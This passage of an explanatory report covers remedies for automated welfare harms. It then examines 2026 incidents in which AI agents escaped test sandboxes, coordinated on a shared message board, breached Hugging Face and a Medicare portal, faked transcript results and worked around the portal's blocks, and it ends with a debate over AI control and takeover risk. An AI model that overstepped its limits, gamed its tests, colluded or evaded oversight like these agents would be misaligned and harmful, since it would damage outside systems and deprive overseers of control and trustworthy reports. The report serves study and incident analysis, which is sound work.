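| Remedy | Time since the system began | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Australian test case, November 2019 | 4 years | One plaintiff, then several hundred thousand people through refunds |
| SyRI judgment, February 2020 | 6 years | Everyone whom the law covered, but without compensation |
| Dutch parliamentary inquiry, December 2020 | Over 7 years | More than 40,000 parents, through a compensation scheme |
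| Australian Royal Commission, July 2023 | 8 years | Robodebt victims, through a further settlement |
| Dutch data-protection fine, December 2021 | Over 8 years | No parent directly |
| Michigan Supreme Court ruling, July 2022 | Almost 9 years | People who claimed from a $20 million settlement |

Courts were most effective when someone could challenge a system as a whole. System Risk Indication (SyRI) let Dutch agencies combine records on work, tax, debts, housing and benefits to flag people for possible fraud. They used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods, and the government would not reveal how it calculated risk. Civil rights groups and a trade union sued in 2018. In February 2020 a court in The Hague held that the law violated the right to private life, because nobody could check how the system worked or defend themselves against its results. The government did not appeal. The plaintiffs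 did not have to show that SyRI had harmed a particular person, so the court could end it before it did damage on the scale of the childcare scandal. However, the judges did not forbid linking records as such, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics called "Super SyRI".

Robodebt's victims first had to challenge their debts individually, and many of the debts were too small to justify hiring a lawyer. When Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the department reduced her debt to zero, which let it avoid a ruling on the method. Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized, continued her case after it withdrew her debt too. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging had given it no lawful basis for her debt. The concession benefited other people far more than it benefited Amato. In 2020 the government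 settled a class action, agreeing to pay A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds.

**Public inquiries** came later but found out more. Holmes could compel ministers and officials to produce documents, and new evidence from her commission led the victims to reopen their settlement. TRT World reported that the government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. Holmes had thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and, according to SBS, had recommended higher welfare payments instead. The New Daily (2023) reported that she also put referrals for civil and criminal action in a sealed chapter. A separate investigation found in 2024 that twelve public servants had broken their code of conduct. Such an inquiry needs a government willing to appoint it. Australia's began only after an election had brought the opposition to power, and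 nobody has held one in Xinjiang.

Under data-protection law, a regulator can in principle act before a victim sues. Since 2018 the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has restricted decisions based "solely" on automated processing. An agency might try to avoid this restriction by having a clerk approve each result. In 2023 the EU's highest court made that harder by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In December 2021 the Dutch regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million over the childcare benefits, but this only moved money from one part of the state to another. A 1988 American law seems better suited to the problem. It generally requires federal agencies to verify a computer match independently and notify the person before they cut a benefit. Either step would have exposed many of Robodebt's errors, if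 officials had taken it seriously. The law does not, however, stop an immigration officer from acting on a match.

A supplier's refusal is faster than any of these, since a company can withhold its product on the day someone asks for it. It could also protect everyone a government wanted to watch, but it fails if another supplier agrees, as happened in South Africa after Polaroid withdrew. Within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, its rival OpenAI announced a contract with the department. OpenAI said that its terms ruled out domestic mass surveillance, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in a leaked memo. Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, but it didn't prevent surveillance, because the department could still buy from whomever it liked. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights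 group that had supported Anthropic in court, argued in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that privacy should not depend on "the whims of private companies" and that Congress should protect it by law.

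## AI agents that reached real systems in 2026

A person gives an AI agent a goal and some tools. The model produces a command, a computer runs it, and the result goes back to the model, which produces the next command. An agent may repeat this loop thousands of times, so it can cause harm through a sequence of commands that no person wrote. In Robodebt, by contrast, officials chose the calculation that the software applied to every case, and the Therac-25's fault was in its code before any patient was treated.

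Training affects how an agent completes tasks. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks, then adjust it so that whatever earned a high score becomes more likely. If an agent scores well by finding the answers online, a form of what researchers call reward hacking, training makes that more likely too. The programmers of the Mars Polar Lander needed to add only one instruction, to ignore an early sensor signal, but an agent's developers would have to rule out every unacceptable way of finishing a task, including ways they have not thought of.

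### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which became publicly available that month, also took part. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

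OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without the internet. But the sandboxes shared an internal server that supplied software packages. Agents left messages for one another on it and used previously unknown flaws to get online through it. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also copied four private code repositories, some internal data and many passwords and access keys. They needed less than 13 hours to get from a single server to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services.

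Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs.

| Date in 2026 | Sign of trouble | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response did not grasp its significance |
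| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents overloaded the package server, and staff found that they had taken control of it | Staff took it offline and rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
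| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of access keys | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |

On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen keys and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights this exchange as how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI told the public the next day, but its agents had entered another company's systems more than a week before OpenAI found out, by which time they had left.

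### What METR's investigators found

OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to study the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

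Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, yet 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the required answers, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scoring program would check how they got each answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

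In July, OpenAI had said that its models were trying to get the test solutions. METR's explanation fits the events better, because the agents already had usable answers. METR's explanation relies partly on the reasoning that models write out before they act. That reasoning is useful evidence of why an agent did something, but it may be incomplete.

The agents divided up the work. One issued hundreds of assignments, and others carried out risky experiments by recruiting agents that were almost out of time. Some of these experiments ruined an agent's own chance of passing but gave the others useful information. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90 percent of them joined in. A few wrote that the activity was unethical and stayed out. Another stopped because Hugging Face was outside its task, but resumed after a different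 agent posted an order to proceed, with a six-minute deadline.

Agents also tampered with the record. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, each logging one agent's actions and reasoning, and at least 96 contained faked results. All the fakes it found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed better ones. Investigators of an AI incident may therefore have to check whether the agent altered its own record, which air crash investigators do not have to do with a flight recorder.

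METR's inquiry had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and they could not run the other. OpenAI set the dates, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions, which left out OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also remove anything confidential from the report. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about the text. It stood by its conclusions, and OpenAI supplied much more data when METR pointed out gaps. The findings on what the agents did are therefore fairly solid, but the inquiry provides no independent evidence on why staff let the tests continue.

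### The Medicare statistics portal

A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website after someone asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed its files and created a small test file.

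Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare web portal as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The portal was an old system that held aggregate figures, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

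The delay in reporting the breach was worse than the damage it did. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not detect the intrusion. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it by 12 August. It did not notify the agency until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and did so by emailing an inbox meant for tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, but the prime minister's office did not hear for nine days. The government told the public on 24 September. OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

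The Medicare breach did less harm than the ExploitGym agents did, but it is more worrying in one respect, because nobody had asked the Medicare agent to attack anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which found a way round. OpenAI had asked the ExploitGym agents to attack software, so they arguably did the kind of thing they were asked to do but hit the wrong target. Agents in both cases lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so neither case shows how often a commercial product would behave like this.

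### Breaches at other developers

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency reported that one model had published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 systems. The evidence on Google is thinner. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, states that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a security test in May. It calls this the first known case of its kind, though Anthropic's earliest breach may have come earlier.

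The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, also lists Meta among the organisations that announced serious failures to contain their agents that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests developers' models for danger, announced such failures too.

METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers by the time it published its recommendations on such cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents include agents acting against their users' intentions, faking results and escaping from tests. Nobody can calculate a rate from this number. Serious breaches may be very rare, since OpenAI searched billions of runs and reported only a handful. But a search finds only what its designers know to look for, and companies choose which incidents to make public.

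### Simulated attacks and real utilities

AISI tests how far AI models can get in attacks on simulated computer networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model failed at a second simulation, which included industrial control equipment, but in May AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in three of ten attempts.

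A later simulation tested whether models would stay within their instructions. The Next Web reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with some safeguards off, carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent.

These results show that models can plan and carry out long attacks, but they are limited evidence of how models would do against a defended water or power company. AISI's networks had no staff trying to stop the intruder, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. A real utility may have unusual old equipment, mechanical safety devices that work independently of software, and operators who can run pumps by hand. Breaking into a control system also may not cause a blackout, because operators run the grid so that it can survive the loss of any one part.

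The simulations could also understate the danger. Hugging Face had real defenders, yet hundreds of cooperating agents got deep into its systems before it cut them off. OpenAI concluded that the abilities measured in AISI's tests carry over to real systems. Small water companies often have weaker security than technology firms.

The security company Dragos described an intruder who used Claude in a campaign against Mexican public bodies, including the water utility in Monterrey. The intruder reached the utility's office network but failed to get from there into its control equipment, so nobody lost water. The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal did not cut off anyone's water or power either.

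### Familiar mistakes and a possible new one

OpenAI had isolated its agents from one another and from the internet but connected all of them to the same package server, the kind of unplanned link Charles Perrow had warned about. Staff looked into the alert of 27 June, understood part of it and let the activity continue, much as happened with the O-ring damage on the space shuttle. The three-month delay between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email resembles the failure to get a valve warning to Three Mile Island.

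Commercial pressure is harder to prove. OpenAI restarted its security tests two days after it took the compromised server offline, and it said its later, stricter controls slowed its research. This shows that the company had a reason to hurry, but not that it acted for that reason.

The agents' coordination looks less familiar. Every copy of Morris's 1988 program followed the plan he had written, whereas the agents in July shared discoveries, assigned work and passed goals to one another, and their activity drifted far from what anyone had asked. OpenAI rebuilt the package server in early July, which wiped the message board, but within days agents had found another way to make one. A boiler can't work around a strengthened seam, and most of the safeguards that engineers developed after accidents rely on a repaired fault staying repaired.

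This behaviour had causes that OpenAI could change. It had trained the experimental model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and it believes this training led to the unauthorised messages. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. OpenAI also estimated that the instructions and software surrounding its public ChatGPT models could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. If so, ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the trouble. But the estimate comes from a test that OpenAI designed itself after the event, and a hundredfold reduction may be too little for a company that runs agents billions of times.

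### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI locked away the experimental model and stopped reinforcement learning on its newest commercial models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. It also began monitoring the written reasoning of its most capable models whenever they train or take tests with tools. OpenAI calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

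Its new rule for severe alerts may matter more. Staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. The rule will work only if staff follow it during tests they care about.

In September, an agent in training got past a network control, and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, OpenAI also delayed a new model's release over safety concerns, days after the Medicare breach became public. Reuters identified the model as GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests worked as a safeguard by catching the problem before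 customers had the model, but OpenAI itself ran them, judged the results and decided how to respond.

METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. One reader on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, went further and asked for the kind of access that American air crash investigators have, and a law requiring it if companies refuse.

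### Gaps in incident reporting

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to report any "serious incident" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the law may not have required it to.

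The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for AI products with a particular use and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. Only harm to property could plausibly cover the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers seem to read "property" as physical objects. The Commission's guidelines and a code of practice that OpenAI signed both add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, but neither is binding on a court.

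A second gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, and the experimental model that led the attack was never for sale. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was for sale from 9 July, and its involvement probably brought the whole incident under the Act. If the experimental model had acted alone, the duty to report would have been doubtful.

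It is also unclear whether companies must report near misses. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may partly explain OpenAI's silence. This is a guess about the company's reasons, but the uncertainty did give it a defensible excuse.

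California's law has similar gaps. On LawAI's reading, a developer must report the theft of a model or a loss of control over one only if somebody is injured or dies. The law also covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure 50 people or cost a billion dollars. It covers models that deceive their developers only where the developer judges that this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. LawAI would require reports of events that anyone can observe, such as a model evading its developer's controls or attacking a computer system, whether or not harm follows. It also favours protecting companies that report from penalties, as in aviation. The existing thresholds leave out most of the incidents that people could learn from before anyone dies, though a broader duty would produce many trivial reports that a regulator would need staff to sort.

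Australia had no such duty. On 10 November its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach. The recommendations include a new AI regulator, possible criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent harm by their models, and some protection for companies that report promptly, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, according to the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), although some headlines announced that reporting would be mandatory. The government kept the review's findings secret. The police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

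## The argument over whether AI risk is new

### Machines that take their orders literally

Decades before the events of 2026, people were already arguing about whether intelligent machines brought a new danger. In May 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a draughts program that improved with practice until it could beat him. Wiener thought this refuted the idea that a machine can do only what its programmer has foreseen. He recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, in which an enchanted broom keeps fetching water, as ordered, until the boy nearly drowns. He wrote that if people start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire".

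Samuel replied in the same journal that September, arguing that a machine has no will and that its output contains only what people put in. He was right about his own program, but Wiener's point does not require a machine to have a will, since the broom in his example had none. In 2026 OpenAI trained an experimental model to be persistent, which led to an attack on Hugging Face that nobody at the company intended.

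Nick Bostrom developed the worry into a longer argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. He argued that such a system could have almost any goal, including a pointless one such as making paperclips. Whatever its goal, it would have reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because it could not pursue the goal once it was off. If it could also improve its own design, it might become very powerful before anyone responded. A system that understood its position would behave well while it was weak, since early misbehaviour would alert its developers. The "treacherous turn" is Bostrom's term for the point at which it stops pretending.

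If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, a good record in tests proves little. His theory is also hard to check, because good and bad behaviour both fit it. The agents of 2026 broke rules while OpenAI's monitoring tools were running, rather than waiting until they were strong, and investigators later found that some had faked results. This suggests that people may get warnings before a system becomes very powerful, although they would have missed any agent that hid its behaviour better.

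### Extinction warnings and older discrimination

On 30 May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that people were a nearer danger than rogue machines, because a reckless or malicious person could use AI to do whatever a rogue AI might do, and much earlier. They also suspected that rules against future rogue systems would strengthen the companies whose leaders had signed. They argued that the signatories should shut down their data centres at once if they thought existing systems might kill everyone, and should put harms already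 under way first if they thought the danger was far off.

Events have only partly confirmed the prediction about people. Someone did use Claude to attack Mexican public bodies, but the break-in at Hugging Face had no human attacker. The argument about urgency also doesn't account for distant dangers that take a long time to prepare for. An engineer who expects a great flood in thirty years may need to start on the dam today. But Lazar and colleagues did want institutions that could both reduce present risks and respond to new ones.

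Two earlier books had described the kind of harm they wanted to put first. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks compared American welfare software to the nineteenth-century poorhouse, which made relief so unpleasant that many people did without it. Indiana hired IBM and other companies to automate its welfare applications in 2006. Over three years the state denied more than a million applications, 54 percent more than in the previous three, often because it treated a missing document as a "failure to cooperate". Eubanks thought the software served an old purpose but differed from the poorhouse in important ways. Software spreads quickly, while a county needed time and money to build a poorhouse. It also processes each applicant separately, without the contact that sometimes led people confined in poorhouses to make common cause.

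The sociologist Ruha Benjamin made a similar argument about race in *Race After Technology* (2019). She coined the phrase "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow segregation laws, for technology that reproduces racial inequality while appearing more objective than the people it replaces. Kroll and colleagues describe an example, a model that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated how ill people were from what their treatment had cost. Because less money is spent on Black patients for the same illness, the model rated them healthier than they were. Its developers had worried about bias but had not realized that using cost would introduce it.

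This supports Benjamin's view that a discriminatory system does not need a prejudiced programmer. It also suggests that software can be easier to correct than people. Researchers who obtained the hospital data showed that predicting illness as well as cost would remove most of the bias, whereas nobody can rerun a doctor's past decisions with one assumption changed. Eubanks and Benjamin give good evidence that automation often harms people who were already being harmed, but this does not show whether AI will also endanger everyone else.

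### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the continuity view in full in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Narayanan had earlier helped write the reply to the extinction statement. A technology can be "normal" in their sense and still have large effects. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan told Mounk that AI might change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades.

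They expect this delay because a better AI method does nothing until companies build products with it and organisations change how they work. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and train workers differently. If AI spreads at a similar pace, regulators will have time to see what goes wrong.

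Companies in a race may still neglect safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an old problem with known solutions. Steamboat owners, meatpackers, mine owners, clothing manufacturers and early airlines all neglected safety because other people suffered the consequences. In their account, once inspections, liability or labelling make a company pay for poor safety, "the race goes away". They see the same pattern in self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and leads the industry. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its California permit and closed. Uber had a lax safety culture and eventually sold its self-driving unit.

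These examples show that regulation can end a race, but they give less reason to expect it to do so quickly. Steamboat boilers killed people for thirty-six years before Congress passed an effective law. It passed a general meat inspection law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* disgusted the public, and the law did more for people who ate meat than for the injured workers Sinclair had written about. New York tightened its factory safety laws after a fire at the Triangle shirtwaist factory killed 146 people in 1911. Four car companies are also a small sample, and Tesla, which critics accuse of testing on its own customers, is still in business. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a case in which regulators were slow, because harms were hard to trace to a particular product.

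Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect countries to race each other in the same way, because a country that uses AI carelessly will mostly suffer the accidents itself. They therefore compare AI to nuclear power, which had no arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. But the damage from an AI accident can also fall abroad. In June 2026 an American company's AI agent broke into an Australian government website, though it did little damage. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, because it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. They are open about this exclusion, but it leaves out military customers, who are the least exposed to lawsuits and inspectors and have the strongest reasons to race.

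Kroll and colleagues came to a similar view of AI from the study of disasters. They argue that AI systems are "not so novel" and that companies keep repeating six old mistakes:

- They misjudge risks.
- They reward growth more than safety.
- They rush constantly.
- They discourage bad news.
- They assume that safe parts make a safe system.
- They push the blame onto operators.

An internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would endanger the bank, and its risk department responded by changing the test's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank collapsed. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise her.

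OpenAI's response to the early warnings about its agents fits several items on this list. The list is less useful for prediction, because Kroll and colleagues began with disasters and looked for mistakes. Many companies rush and discourage bad news without having a disaster. Kroll and colleagues also reject talk of existential risk because they think it distracts from real systems. But a disaster can have organisational causes and still be partly due to the technology. A badly run company whose software only followed fixed steps would not have had some 700 agents join an attack that nobody had planned.

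### The case against extraordinary intervention

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the economy but not of safety. He argued that even AI developers cannot predict what their models will be able to do, so governments may need to stop companies from selling some of them. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 with a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They considered a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses the normal process of making law.

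Their main objection is that a government trying to keep powerful AI scarce would have to restrict more models, and perhaps research, every year. In their view, AI has no scarce ingredient that governments could guard, like the enriched uranium in a bomb, and rivals catch up with the leading models within months. In the 1990s, the US government tried to limit the spread of encryption software because criminals might use it. Court rulings and the government's own decisions later removed most of the limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

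Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Examples for AI include checking orders for synthetic DNA and paying experts to find flaws in the software of schools, hospitals and power grids. They point out that tools called fuzzers, which feed a program many unusual inputs, have long found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, and defenders benefited most from them.

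The encryption case is a good warning against banning a useful technology in a panic. The comparison with fuzzers looks weaker now than it did in May. A fuzzer reports the flaws it finds to whoever is running it, but in July OpenAI's agents found flaws and used them to enter another company's systems. Resilience also needs governments to pass laws, spend money and coordinate many agencies, which Narayanan and Kapoor admit the American government does badly. If that continues, delaying the release of a dangerous model by a few months may be worth more than they acknowledge.

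### Must a system prove reliable before it gets access?

The continuity view relies heavily on the idea that nobody lets a system make important decisions until it has handled minor ones well. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A system that took orders so literally would never get control of a factory, so Bostrom's disaster could not begin.

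This argument covers only the access that people choose to give, a gap that the events of 2026 exposed. The experimental model that led the attack on Hugging Face had not earned anyone's trust. By OpenAI's account, it gained access to other computers during a test meant to measure its abilities. Testing a dangerous ability may itself be dangerous, and a company has to run the first test before it has any results to show that the model is safe.

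The argument also assumes that a failed test leads promptly to a redesign. OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehave in May and June but let the tests continue. After the attack, the company locked the model away, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results. So the check that Narayanan and Kapoor describe exists, but the first time, it worked only after agents had entered other companies' systems.

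Customers, too, sometimes want to use AI before it is reliable. The US defence department demanded Claude for all lawful uses while Anthropic was warning that the model was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis sold by the medical software company Epic. The tool had done well in Epic's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor use this example to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models, but the tool was already in use before outsiders discovered how bad it was.

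*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users, rather than the most careful, set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors said they used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without formal hospital approval. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an update, and millions of people kept using it. The 76 percent figure exaggerates how much authority AI had, since a doctor may ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan without letting it choose the treatment. But the study does show that a product can enter important work without going through the institutions that would have tested it.

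The claim describes careful organisations well, but it does not necessarily hold for catastrophic systems. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed the incidents in September 2026, in AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They wrote that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack and that the law should make AI companies liable for what their agents do. But they also said that controlling agents is not a solved problem. They argued that as agents improve, people will keep control only by investing in research, in tools that developers can use, and in changes to how companies are run. In 2025 they had said that keeping control required no technical breakthroughs. They are still cautiously optimistic, but they now ask considerably more of AI companies.

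### Self-improvement and the limits of control

The AI Futures Project disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI that does AI research. In 2025 the project expected that within two to ten years AI would begin to improve itself in a loop. In its view, slow adoption by factories and hospitals would then not matter, because the important adopters would be AI companies, governments and armed forces.

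A simplified example with invented figures shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose AI does all the research, its research speed doubles each time its quality doubles, and the first doubling takes 12 months. Improvements also get harder to find, so each doubling needs *q* times as much work as the last and, at twice the speed, takes *q*/2 times as long.

| *q* | Second doubling | Third doubling | What happens |
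|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 9 months | 6.75 months | Progress keeps accelerating |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 months | Progress continues at a steady rate |
| 3 | 18 months | 27 months | Progress slows down |

With *q* at 1.5, the doublings get so short that the formula fits infinitely many into 48 months. In reality, a shortage of chips, the time that experiments take, or some other limit would stop this. Narayanan and Kapoor think such limits will matter early, and that AI's role in research will grow gradually. The AI Futures Project also expects no sudden jump, but replies that smooth growth can still be very fast.

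Nobody has measured *q* for research that AI does alone, because AI cannot yet do every part of it. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their essays, lists one from August 2026 that argues from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are too few to establish a limit, and agents have improved quickly. But if the essay is right, the loop that the AI Futures Project described had not closed by that summer.

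The AI Futures Project is more convincing when it argues that human ability is not a natural limit. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because learning on real roads is slow and dangerous. The AI Futures Project answered that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the slowness comes from present methods, not from driving itself. Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. The Forecasting Research Institute, which compares forecasts by people and models, has since found that models beat the median member of the public but still trail the best human forecasters. It expects models to match those forecasters in 2027. That would make the prediction look less likely but would not refute it, since matching people is not meaningfully outperforming them.

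The two sides differ less on control than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project supports monitoring AI and restricting what it can access, as long as its abilities are close to human. It compares controlling much more capable systems to counter-espionage, where an intelligence service with excellent computer security must still worry about whether its own officers are loyal. But nobody has yet had to contain such a system. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and cut the agents off. If known methods would also have prevented the attack, ordinary security remains worth having for existing agents.

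Joshua Joseph of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies technology and society, expects there will be AI agents that nobody can control or answer for. In Harvard Magazine's *Treat AI Like a New Species, Harvard Scientist Says* (2026), he suggests regarding them as something like a new species. To stop such an agent, people would have to trace the harm to it, find the computers running it and have the power to switch them off, which they might lack if the computers were abroad. The OpenAI agents never reached this stage, because they ran on OpenAI's own computers and the company could stop them once it understood what they were doing.

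Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk because the worst outcomes rely on abilities that no system has shown. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements ruled the collision out. The AI Futures Project objects that people take nuclear war seriously even though forecasters disagree about it too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. The project also notes that many people dismissed a COVID pandemic as unproven in early March 2020.

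This is a fair reply to anyone who treats an unproven danger as no danger. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite do that, since they recommend some precautions that would help whether or not the danger is real. COVID is also a convenient example because the alarm about it proved right. The AI Futures Project admits that other alarms, such as the fear of Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded, but it does not count how often each kind of alarm was right.

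### Rulers who no longer need cooperating people

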